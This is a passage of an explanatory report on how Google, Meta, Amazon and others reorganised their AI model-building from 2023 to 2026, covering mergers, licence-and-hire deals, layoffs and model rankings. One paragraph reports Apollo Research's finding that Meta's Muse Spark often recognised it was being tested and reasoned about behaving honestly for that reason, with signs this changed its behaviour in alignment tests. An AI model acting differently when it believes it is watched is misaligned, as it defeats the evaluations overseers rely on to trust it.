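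Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months. Pooling the two laboratories' compute therefore gave Google a useful but modest one-time gain, equal to about half a year's growth. The benefit of combining their staff is harder to measure but may have been larger, because each laboratory could now use the other's methods directly in its models.

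### Who led the merged unit

Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and was to lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of multimodal models that became Gemini. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis called this an "elevated role". In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) reported, citing unnamed people, that Dean was moving out of management. Both descriptions can be true, and in practice Hassabis was now in charge of Brain's researchers.

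Hassabis announced in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), his note to staff, that Zoubin Ghahramani, who had been leading Brain, would report to DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also chair a new scientific board with members from both labs. Eli Collins joined as head of product. Neither note mentioned job cuts, so the merger was simply a consolidation, though it came three months after company-wide layoffs.

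Google spent the next eighteen months moving more teams into the unit.

| Date | What moved | Who was in charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain joined DeepMind | Hassabis, with Dean as chief scientist |
| April 2023 | The rest of Google Research stayed separate | James Manyika |
| April 2024 | Google Research's remaining model-building teams went to Google DeepMind | Hassabis |
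| October 2024 | The Gemini app team left the search and advertising group for Google DeepMind | Sissie Hsiao, reporting to Hassabis |

The transfer of April 2024 shows that the merger had not fully ended the duplication. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai said the transfer would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give product teams a single point of access to the models. Teams responsible for the safe use of AI also moved. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, the theory of machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. Its researchers had a clearer remit, but they had lost the work that was attracting most of the company's new money.

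The October transfer concerned the work done after a model's main training run. Hsiao's team ran Google's chatbot and could see where Gemini's answers failed, but the people who could retrain it worked elsewhere. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to improve "feedback loops" and get new models to users faster. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run search and advertising, became chief technologist, and Nick Fox took his place. Peers, in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, saw the change as a belated correction of a mistake that had held Google back against OpenAI. By moving a product team to the researchers, Google also went against the theory behind Meta's 2022 reorganisation, which had sent AI researchers to the product teams.

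Merging the two laboratories was difficult. They had different cultures and code, and they disagreed about remote work, according to Victor in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*. The eight-hour time difference between London and California was another obstacle. Kavukcuoglu recalled that team organisation had mattered little when AI research was academic exploration, but said a frontier model needed "a focused operation". Google had hoped to launch Gemini in the autumn of 2023 but released it on 6 December, just over seven months after the merger.

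### Hiring a start-up without buying it

In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each absorbed most of the research leadership of a start-up through a licence-and-hire deal. The details vary, but the usual sequence is simple:

1. The start-up sells the large firm a non-exclusive licence to its models, usually for one big payment.
2. The large firm offers jobs to the founders and to the researchers it wants, and the start-up agrees not to object.
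3. The start-up uses the fee to repay its investors.
4. The company survives under a new chief executive, with its name, its remaining staff and whatever product it can still afford to run.

Deals that combine a licence with job offers appeal to firms in large part because they are fast. In 2024, a firm that bought shares or assets worth more than about $120 million generally had to notify the American government and wait. A non-exclusive licence and job offers normally fell outside that rule, so the researchers could start work within days.

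| | Inflection and Microsoft | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Reported price | $650m | about $330m | $2.7bn |
| Who moved | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | David Luan, other founders and most of about 100 staff | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of some 130 staff |
| What stayed | A company selling AI to businesses | A smaller company selling AI agents | A popular chatbot app that relied on other developers' models |

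Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months before, partly from Microsoft, and its chatbot, Pi, had been praised but earned little revenue. Reportedly, about $620 million of the $650 million was for the licence and the rest was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, took over a new division, Microsoft AI, which ran the company's consumer products. The deal came four months after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. That episode had shown Microsoft how much it depended on a company it did not control, and Suleyman's team gave it people who could build its own models.

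Luan founded Adept after he left Google. The company built agents that operate ordinary office software and had raised more than $400 million. When the deal with Amazon became public, Adept said that training its own general models while also building a product would have required raising much more money. Luan had blamed Google for spreading its compute too thinly, but Adept couldn't buy enough compute. At Amazon, he joined Rohit Prasad's artificial general intelligence group.

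Google paid by far the most, largely to rehire Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer. He had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot that he and De Freitas had built. The $2.7 billion reported by The Wall Street Journal bought out Character.AI's investors and paid for the licence. On his return, Shazeer became one of Gemini's three technical leaders, with Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He stayed less than two years, announcing in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Paying billions mainly for people carries the risk that they will leave, which doesn't apply to the patents and software a firm owns after buying a company.

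Competition authorities took an interest in the three deals but had blocked none of them by the end of 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went furthest legally, deciding in September 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of Inflection's business, because a team with its know-how and a licence to the company's technology could count as a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much.

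The European Commission also thought that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but Inflection's sales were too low for an automatic review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a cancer-testing company, that national authorities could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. In November, Germany's authority also concluded that the deal was a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to have jurisdiction. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal and asked Amazon about Adept, according to press reports. According to reports in 2025, the Justice Department was examining Google's agreement with Character.AI.

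The British reasoning is sound for each deal alone, because each start-up had a tiny share of the market. It is weaker for the deals together, because all three start-ups stopped competing to build frontier models within months of each other, and their researchers went to firms that were already among the largest buyers of compute. Some would probably have stopped anyway. Adept's explanation suggests that the cost of training was driving it out before Amazon made an offer. If so, blocking the deal would have kept the company going but done little to preserve competition.

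### Did merging help Google catch up?

Pichai said in April 2024 that combining the laboratories had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in November 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI declared its own code red. These events seemed to support Pichai's claim, but Gemini 3 came 31 months after the merger, and much else had changed by then.

Google had far more computing power. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025, a larger increase than the doubling that two equal laboratories could have got by sharing their chips. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby stresses that Hassabis had a parent company with a huge cash flow, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising funds. Google also designs its own AI chips, which by late 2025 were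 good enough for Anthropic to agree to use them (Fortune, 2025).

The founders had also come back. Sergey Brin had stepped away from daily work in 2019, but by 2023 he was in the office three or four days a week. According to Lichtenberg, Hassabis said that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on Gemini, and that Larry Page was involved in strategy. A founder with that much authority can settle an argument over chips quickly. Outsiders cannot tell how much Brin's own work improved the models, and Hassabis was unlikely to play it down in an interview. Shazeer's return in 2024 is another possible reason the models improved.

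Later events make all these explanations look incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Gemini 3, and by August 2026 Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months after disappointing internal tests, according to CTech. The laboratories were still merged, and Alphabet was spending more than ever. Brin had urged hundreds of staff to move faster at a town hall meeting in April. Later in August, Google changed the unit's leadership. A lead depends on what rivals release in the same few months, so a single model's ranking is a poor measure of whether a reorganisation worked.

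The timing of reorganisations also makes their effects hard to judge. A person quoted by Fortune said that when something at Google performs badly, the usual response is a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of compute. If firms reorganise at their low points, some of the later improvement would have happened anyway, through work already under way or better luck.

The strongest argument for the merger is that Google couldn't have afforded to train two frontier models in 2023, which is very plausible given the cost of a large training run. A shared effort at least stopped the two groups from competing for the same chips and engineers. Meta, a loose comparison, kept its language-model builders in separate groups for longer, and by the spring of 2025 its models had fallen well behind Google's. But Meta had also lost many of the researchers who wrote the LLaMA paper, and it had neither Google's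 long experience with its own AI chips nor a second laboratory of DeepMind's quality to merge with.

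## Meta's new AI division and its 600 job cuts, 2025

Meta's weakness became public on 5 April 2025, when it released Llama 4, its latest language model. Developers who tried it were disappointed. *Muse Spark* (2026), a report by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the two released versions, Maverick and Scout, only 18 and 13 points on an index of general ability.

Meta also damaged its reputation by how it presented the model. It entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and that version came second. The version that developers could download ranked far lower. Some critics accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which a Meta executive said was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged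 a little bit" because the team used different models for different tests. That differs from training on test questions, so the executive's denial may still be accurate.

In April, Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, while it was still in training. Behemoth was meant to be much stronger than the smaller Llama 4 models and to help train them. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed its release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Zuckerberg began to run Meta's AI effort himself.

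### A new division under an outsider

In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels and prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Much like the licence-and-hire deals of 2024, the deal gave Meta the person it wanted and Scale's investors cash, while Scale continued under a new chief executive. Meta's stake carried no voting rights, which probably made a challenge from competition authorities less likely when the Federal Trade Commission was already trying to break Meta up in court. According to The Information, Zuckerberg had been willing to invest $5 billion and Wang had asked for $20 billion.

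Zuckerberg also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who refused. He discussed buying the start-ups Thinking Machines Lab and Perplexity but did not reach a deal.

On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division under Alexandr Wang that took in nearly all of Meta's existing AI groups, including the research laboratory FAIR. In his memo, he named eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, took charge of AI products. In July, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the division's chief scientist.

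OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that these were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down a Meta offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. At least two recruits still went back to OpenAI within weeks.

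A package of $250 million over four years comes to $62.5 million a year. Ten such packages would cost as much a year as 625 employees at $1 million each, so a firm can spend more on ten recruits than it saves by dismissing hundreds of people.

In August Wang divided the division into four groups. Two months later Meta cut jobs in three of them.

| Group | Leader | Work | In the October cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
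| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Large language models | Spared, and still hiring |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Longer-term research | Lost jobs |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | AI in consumer products | Lost jobs |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Systems for training and running models | Lost jobs |

Research, products and infrastructure now all reported to one executive. In 2022 Bosworth had defended spreading AI teams among the product divisions, and in 2023 Zuckerberg had only partly reversed this. But within the reunited division, Meta also separated the people building the next model more sharply from everyone else by putting them in TBD Lab, a new group with its own recruits and pay.

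### What Meta cut on 22 October

Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand roles in the division on 22 October 2025. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* reported, citing a memo by Wang, that the cuts would fall on FAIR, the AI product teams and the AI infrastructure teams. TBD Lab, which employed many of the expensive new recruits, lost nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The lab was still recruiting, and Axios named two recent arrivals, Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab.

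Wang encouraged the affected employees to apply for other jobs at Meta and expected most of them to find one. If most did, the cuts were as much a reassignment as a layoff, and fewer than 600 people left the company. Meta did not publish how many found new jobs there.

The day before the cuts, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a $27 billion venture to finance Hyperion, a very large data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. Outside investors supplied most of the cash for construction. Meta would build the site and rent it back on leases with an initial term of four years, which it could extend. Meta also promised to pay the investors if it left and the site was worth less than an agreed amount.

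The two announcements were probably not a trade of people for machines. Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, set the cuts beside the $72 billion that Meta had promised to invest that year, and rejected the idea that poor returns on this money explained them. The small size of the likely saving supports his view. If each of the 600 jobs cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, Meta would save $600 million a year, or about three days of its capital expenditure in 2025. At that rate it would take 45 years to save the cost of Hyperion. Meta also did not need the money that week, because it had just arranged for Blue Owl's investors to pay.

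Meta said it made the cuts to move faster. Axios reported that managers had concluded the older AI groups were too bureaucratic, and that some months earlier Zuckerberg had become worried that those groups weren't producing breakthroughs or better models. His worry may explain which units lost staff better than bureaucracy does. Wang could have looked for surplus staff in every group, including his own TBD Lab, but that lab was only a few months old and had no record to be judged on.

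### Fewer people, fewer conversations

Wang wrote in his memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing". Software managers have known a version of this argument since 1975, when Fred Brooks, who had run a huge programming project at IBM, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the work of coordinating people can grow faster than the number of people.

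In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A group of 3,000 has 4,498,500 pairs and a group of 2,400 has 2,878,800. Cutting 20% of the staff therefore removes 36% of the pairs.

The 3,000 is a round number for the size of the division. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained after the cuts, which would mean that it started with about 3,600. If so, Meta removed 17% of the staff and 31% of the pairs. The share of pairs removed is still larger than the share of staff, so on paper the cuts work well for Wang.

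In real organisations, though, very few of these pairs talk to each other. In a hypothetical division of 3,000 people in 300 teams of ten, suppose everyone talks to the other nine members of their team, and each team's leader also talks to the other 299 leaders. Then 58,350 pairs talk to each other, about 1.3% of those possible. The effect of losing 600 people from this division depends on which people leave.

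| How the invented division loses 600 people | Pairs in use before | Pairs in use after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 4,498,500 | 2,878,800 | 36% |
| Managers close 60 whole teams | 58,350 | 39,480 | 32% |
| Managers remove two people from every team, but no leaders | 58,350 | 53,250 | 9% |

Most of the coordination in this example is between leaders, so it falls a lot when teams close but very little when they only shrink. A manager who wanted fewer conversations would close projects or remove a layer of management. Meta did not say how many teams it closed.

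Pairs are also a poor measure of what slows a decision. Suppose a researcher who wants to change the training data needs agreement from the research, product and infrastructure groups. If each group loses a fifth of its staff, the researcher still needs three agreements, and may wait longer for each because the remaining staff are busier. The cuts left all four of Wang's groups in place. To reduce the number of agreements needed, he would have had to remove a group's right to be consulted. He may well have done that too, but it doesn't require dismissing anyone.

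Cutting 600 people also risks losing knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a training system's filter discards certain web pages or which network fault looks like a software error. Suppose two people understand each of 500 parts of such a system, and managers cut one person in five without regard to what they know. The chance that both people go is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 20 parts lose everyone who understood them. If only one person understands each part, the number is 100. Managers have some idea of who knows what, so the true loss would be smaller. But making each remaining person more "load-bearing" also means that the next resignation does more harm.

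Some of the people laid off did work close to Meta's main goal. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, wrote on X that Meta had laid him off, along with several members of his team. He had worked on how language models reason and how to train them with less memory.

Wang's argument is more convincing as a case for TBD Lab, a small group with a great deal of compute and direct access to the chief executive, than as a reason for cutting the other three groups. Those cuts did not make TBD Lab any smaller, though they might have helped it indirectly if the other groups had been competing for its chips or insisting on a say in its plans.

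### Yann LeCun leaves

LeCun founded FAIR in 2013 and stopped managing it in 2018, when he became chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau, who led the laboratory after him, left in May 2025. After the reorganisation, LeCun reported to Wang, who had built a successful company but had no comparable research record. On 19 November, four weeks after the cuts, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

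LeCun had disagreed with Meta's direction for years. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun thinks such models will reach a dead end, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves and because predicting words is a poor basis for planning. He wants to build world models, which learn how a scene is likely to change and what effect an action would have.

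FAIR had published an example, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, the month Zuckerberg founded the new division. The system learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers hid parts of each clip. One network turned the visible parts into a compact description, and another predicted the description of the hidden parts. Because the system predicted descriptions rather than pixels, it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. The researchers then trained it further on about 62 hours of video from robot arms. To pick up an object, the system predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose result was closest to a picture of the goal.

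This was interesting science, but Meta had no large business in robots, and the model could not answer users' questions on WhatsApp. Wang's division needed a better language model quickly. LeCun probably could not have kept much influence there, because he publicly doubted the technology the division was spending its money on.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who also runs the medical software company Nabla, is its chief executive. Several of its other leaders previously worked at Meta, including Mike Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, and Pascale Fung. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. This was the largest first funding round a European start-up had ever raised.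 The company does not expect to sell a product for about five years.

### Was FAIR expendable?

There is a fair case that Meta was right to cut jobs at FAIR. The lab had lost responsibility for Meta's language models in 2023, when the product group took over Llama, so by 2025 the company's most urgent project did not depend on it. FAIR published most of its results, and competitors could use them for free. Some of its best people had already left. Meta's next model, Muse Spark, appeared less than six months after the cuts and was far better than Llama 4.

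Meta could also benefit from LeCun's ideas without employing him. He said that Meta would be a partner of the new company. If world models succeed, Meta can license them or read the papers, while others pay for the research that fails.

However, FAIR produced the original LLaMA and PyTorch, and a manager looking for next year's product would have had no obvious reason to fund either at the start. FAIR was also not responsible for Llama 4, so by cutting its staff Meta punished it for a failure that was mostly another group's. Muse Spark's success is weaker evidence for the cuts than it seems, because Meta began rebuilding its training methods months before them and the group that built the model lost no staff. It is also impossible to know what model Meta would have made with FAIR intact.

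Suppose that keeping LeCun's line of research would have cost Meta $200 million a year for ten years. The $2 billion total is under 3% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 alone. If the research had a one in fifty chance of becoming worth $100 billion to Meta, the expected return would have covered the cost. Investors in AMI Labs accepted broadly similar odds. Meta could still buy the results later, but it would have to bid against other buyers, and the sellers would know what the results were worth.

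Zuckerberg wanted one direction with enough chips to pursue it, while FAIR's researchers wanted some of those chips for other work. Money was probably not the real obstacle. Much of FAIR was probably expendable if the goal was to catch up within a year. The decision looks more doubtful for a company that expects to be building AI in 2035, although language models have kept improving quickly since LeCun left, which so far counts against his prediction.

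### Muse Spark and its successors

Zuckerberg kept reorganising while the new model was in training. In March 2026 Meta set up an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth, not to Wang. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal memo described its job as building a "data engine" to improve the models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. The new organisation also gave Meta a second centre of AI work, nine months after the company had gathered all that work into one. Company-wide layoffs followed in May.

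Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Some accounts give July, probably because Meta released version 1.1 on 9 July (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*).

In the April announcement Meta said it had rebuilt its methods for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, over the previous nine months. To test them, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to the results and estimated how much compute the new methods would need to reach a given level of performance. They concluded that it was less than a tenth of what Llama 4 Maverick had needed. A tenfold gain was equivalent to about a year and a half of growth in the industry's largest training runs at the time, compared with the half year or so that Google gained by merging its two laboratories. But part of Meta's gain was catching up, because Maverick was a weak starting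 point and other developers had also improved their methods in the meantime.

Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points, which put it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 had scored 18. That is a large improvement, though the comparison somewhat favours Muse Spark because it reasons at length before answering and the Llama 4 models did not. Muse Spark did well with images and instructions but less well on long agentic tasks, and Meta admitted to gaps there and in coding. Meta's shares rose 6% on the day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

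Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive people, found that of all the models it had observed, Muse Spark most often recognised that it was being tested. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests, but the company decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

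Meta then released new versions quickly. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index several times during the year, and the original Muse Spark's score dropped from 52 to 43 on the version in use by July. The scores in the table can therefore be compared only with rivals' scores on the same version of the index.

| Model | Date | Score | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | Fourth |
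| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51 | 9 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | September 2026 | 62 | 4 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | 44 | 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

In the summer, version 1.1 also came sixth in Arena's blind comparisons, in which people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Its price was unusually low for its ability, as Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) also found. In August, version 1.2 came fifth on Artificial Analysis' test of office work (2026).

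The division's high point came in September 2026, ten months after the cuts and fourteen after Zuckerberg founded it. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), only two Anthropic models scored above the preview version of Meta's model, and the generally available version tied with OpenAI's best.

Meta trained Muse Wonder, a larger model, at its Prometheus data centre. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the model as the outcome of a fourteen-month overhaul and reports leading results on several tests of agents. However, on the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced at the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46. Muse Wonder scored 44, behind all of them, and cost $6.95 per task to run, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest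 model scoring 36* (2026).

Some of this fall comes from the new index, which seems to spread models out more. When the tests changed, the best model's lead over the best open model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. That comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet released it for download. The new index also relies mainly on private questions, which developers can't prepare for. Meta's earlier models may have gained from concentrating on the kinds of task in public tests. Meta's own comparison suggests this, because the larger version of Muse Wonder did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted.

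Meta has done better with cheap models. Muse Ember, released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. That may be worth more to Meta than having the best model, because it gives its assistant away to billions of people. The new division took Meta from far behind the leaders to close behind them in about a year, then lost some of that ground. The recruits, the compute and the new training methods all arrived at the same time, and there is less reason to credit the October cuts for the progress than any of these.

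### Closed models, then open ones again

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training, so anyone could download and run them, but it kept Muse Spark's weights private. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

The new policy suited the new division. Meta had attracted researchers to FAIR by letting them publish, but was now attracting them with money. A firm that pays $250 million for one person's knowledge has a strong reason not to share the results with competitors. Llama had won Meta influence among developers, but other companies earned more by selling access to their models.

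On 10 August 2026 Meta changed course again by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, under a licence that allows almost any use (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with Chinese ones. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta might also be trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called Meta's AI strategy "struggling".

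Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it published Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses 42 billion at a time. The licence is free for many developers but restricts some commercial use. Meta had already released two stronger models, Muse Spark 1.3 and then Muse Wonder on 12 October, and kept the weights of both private. Opening the weaker model won back some goodwill among developers and gave Meta's strongest rivals very little.

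## Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, xAI and Alibaba, late 2025 to mid-2026

Between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, xAI and Alibaba also changed who ran their AI model-building. All but Apple were spending heavily on chips at the time, so Apple's case helps test whether the cost of compute drives these reorganisations.

### Amazon cuts 30,000 office jobs

On 28 October 2025, six days after Meta's cuts, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that the company would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Most of those affected had 90 days to look for another job at Amazon. On 28 January, Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more cuts, saying that some teams had not finished their changes in October. The two rounds came to nearly 9% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees.

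Galetti wrote that Amazon wanted fewer layers of management and was moving resources towards its "biggest bets". Two days later chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and, for the moment, not really driven by AI either. "It's culture," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*). He argued that years of rapid growth had added managers and weakened the authority of the people doing the work. The October cuts did fall mostly on middle managers, but in June Jassy had told staff that AI would let Amazon operate with fewer people.

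Amazon (2026) reported that its operating income rose from $68.6 billion in 2024 to $80.0 billion in 2025, but its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. The company spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment in 2025.

Cutting the 30,000 jobs would save Amazon $6 billion a year if each cost $200,000 a year, which is a guess. That is about 11 days of the $200 billion of capital expenditure it planned for 2026, but more than half of its 2025 free cash flow and nearly half of that year's $13 billion rise in depreciation and similar charges. The savings couldn't pay for the data centres, but they could noticeably soften the effect on profit. Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for severance in the third quarter of 2025 and $730 million in the fourth, or about $84,000 a job if the two charges cover both rounds of cuts. If each job did cost $200,000 a year, Amazon would recover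 that in five months.

### Models and chips under one executive

On 17 December 2025, Jassy reorganised Amazon's main research unit, the AGI team, which built the company's Nova models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could learn and reason as broadly as a person. In a memo that Amazon published, Jassy moved the team into a new organisation with the groups that design the company's chips and quantum computers. Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years, would lead the new organisation and report to Jassy.

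Rohit Prasad, who had led the AGI team, was leaving at the end of the year. He had previously been head scientist for Alexa, and Fortune (2025) reported that former Alexa executives had held almost all the senior posts in his team. DeSantis came from infrastructure, where he had launched Amazon's rented-server business in 2006, arranged the purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and later run the data centres. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, was to provide the machine-learning expertise and took over the group that trains the base model. He had joined in 2024, when Amazon licensed the technology of his robotics start-up, Covariant, and hired its team.

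DeSantis made the technical case for the new organisation in an interview that Amazon published soon afterwards. A firm that makes cheaper chips can train a bigger model for the same money. Model researchers can also help chip designers, because a chip takes years to develop and researchers have some idea of what models will need by the time it is ready.

The size of the first benefit follows from the formula for the cost of a training run, *C* × *p* / (*F* × *u*), where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *p* is the hourly cost of a chip, *F* is the number of operations the chip can do in an hour at full speed, and *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips never reach full speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Engineers who know both the model and the chip can reduce the waiting, and a firm that designs its own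 chips avoids paying another company's profit margin.

Suppose a run needs 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second.

| Invented case | Chip cost per hour | Share of full speed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from an outside supplier | $2.00 | 40% | $33.3m |
| The same chips, with better-matched software | $2.00 | 50% | $26.7m |
| The firm's own chips, with better-matched software | $1.40 | 50% | $18.7m |

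With its own chips, the firm could do about 1.8 times as much training for the original $33.3 million. By the scaling formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, that would reduce the avoidable part of a model's error by about 8%. The 1.8-fold increase equals four or five months of growth in the industry's largest training runs at the 2024 pace, slightly less than Google gained by pooling the chips of two laboratories. Unlike pooling, cheaper chips also save money each time a customer uses the model.

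The second benefit, researchers' advice to chip designers, is harder to quantify, but Amazon's plans for its next AI chip illustrate it. Amazon expects to start delivering Trainium4 in 2027, with six times Trainium3's arithmetic speed on four-bit numbers and four times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data. A chip calculates and fetches data at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its overall speed.

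If one step of a model on Trainium3 needs 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 4 of fetching data, the step lasts 6 milliseconds because the two overlap. Trainium4 would cut both to 1 millisecond, so the model would run six times as fast. A model that needs 2 milliseconds of arithmetic and 8 of fetching would run only four times as fast, because its step would shrink from 8 milliseconds to 2 and the extra arithmetic speed would be wasted. Amazon's chip designers therefore have to guess which sort of model people will be running in 2027, and whether researchers will by then be able to train accurately with four-bit numbers.

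This is a good case for cooperation but a weaker one for a single boss. Google's chip and model teams have worked closely for years without sharing a head below the chief executive. DeSantis wanted Amazon's teams to be "loosely coupled", so that they could help each other without slowing each other down. Amazon's chip designers also had a better source of advice in Anthropic than in the Nova team. Anthropic was training its Claude models on a cluster of more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips and knew far more about frontier models than Amazon did. It might be a little less willing to share its plans with an executive who also ran a competing model team.

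A shared boss is most useful when the chip and research groups want different things. Amazon's in-house chips were generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $10 billion, GeekWire reported in February, and the company expected customers to have claimed nearly all its Trainium3 chips by mid-2026. Amazon could not rent out any chips that Abbeel's researchers used. DeSantis could argue for either use with some authority. But he had spent a decade building up the chip business, so he might keep his researchers on Trainium even when Nvidia's chips suited them better.

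The quantum computing team is much less relevant here. DeSantis expected it to need many years to produce anything useful, though he thought Annapurna's experience of making chips in volume would eventually help.

### One model instead of many

David Luan, who had joined Amazon through the Adept deal and ran its AGI Lab in San Francisco, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. He said that with AGI "so close", he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities, according to GeekWire. In June DeSantis conceded that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, as eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* reported. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that he hoped to close the gap within a year with help from Amazon's own chips and data.

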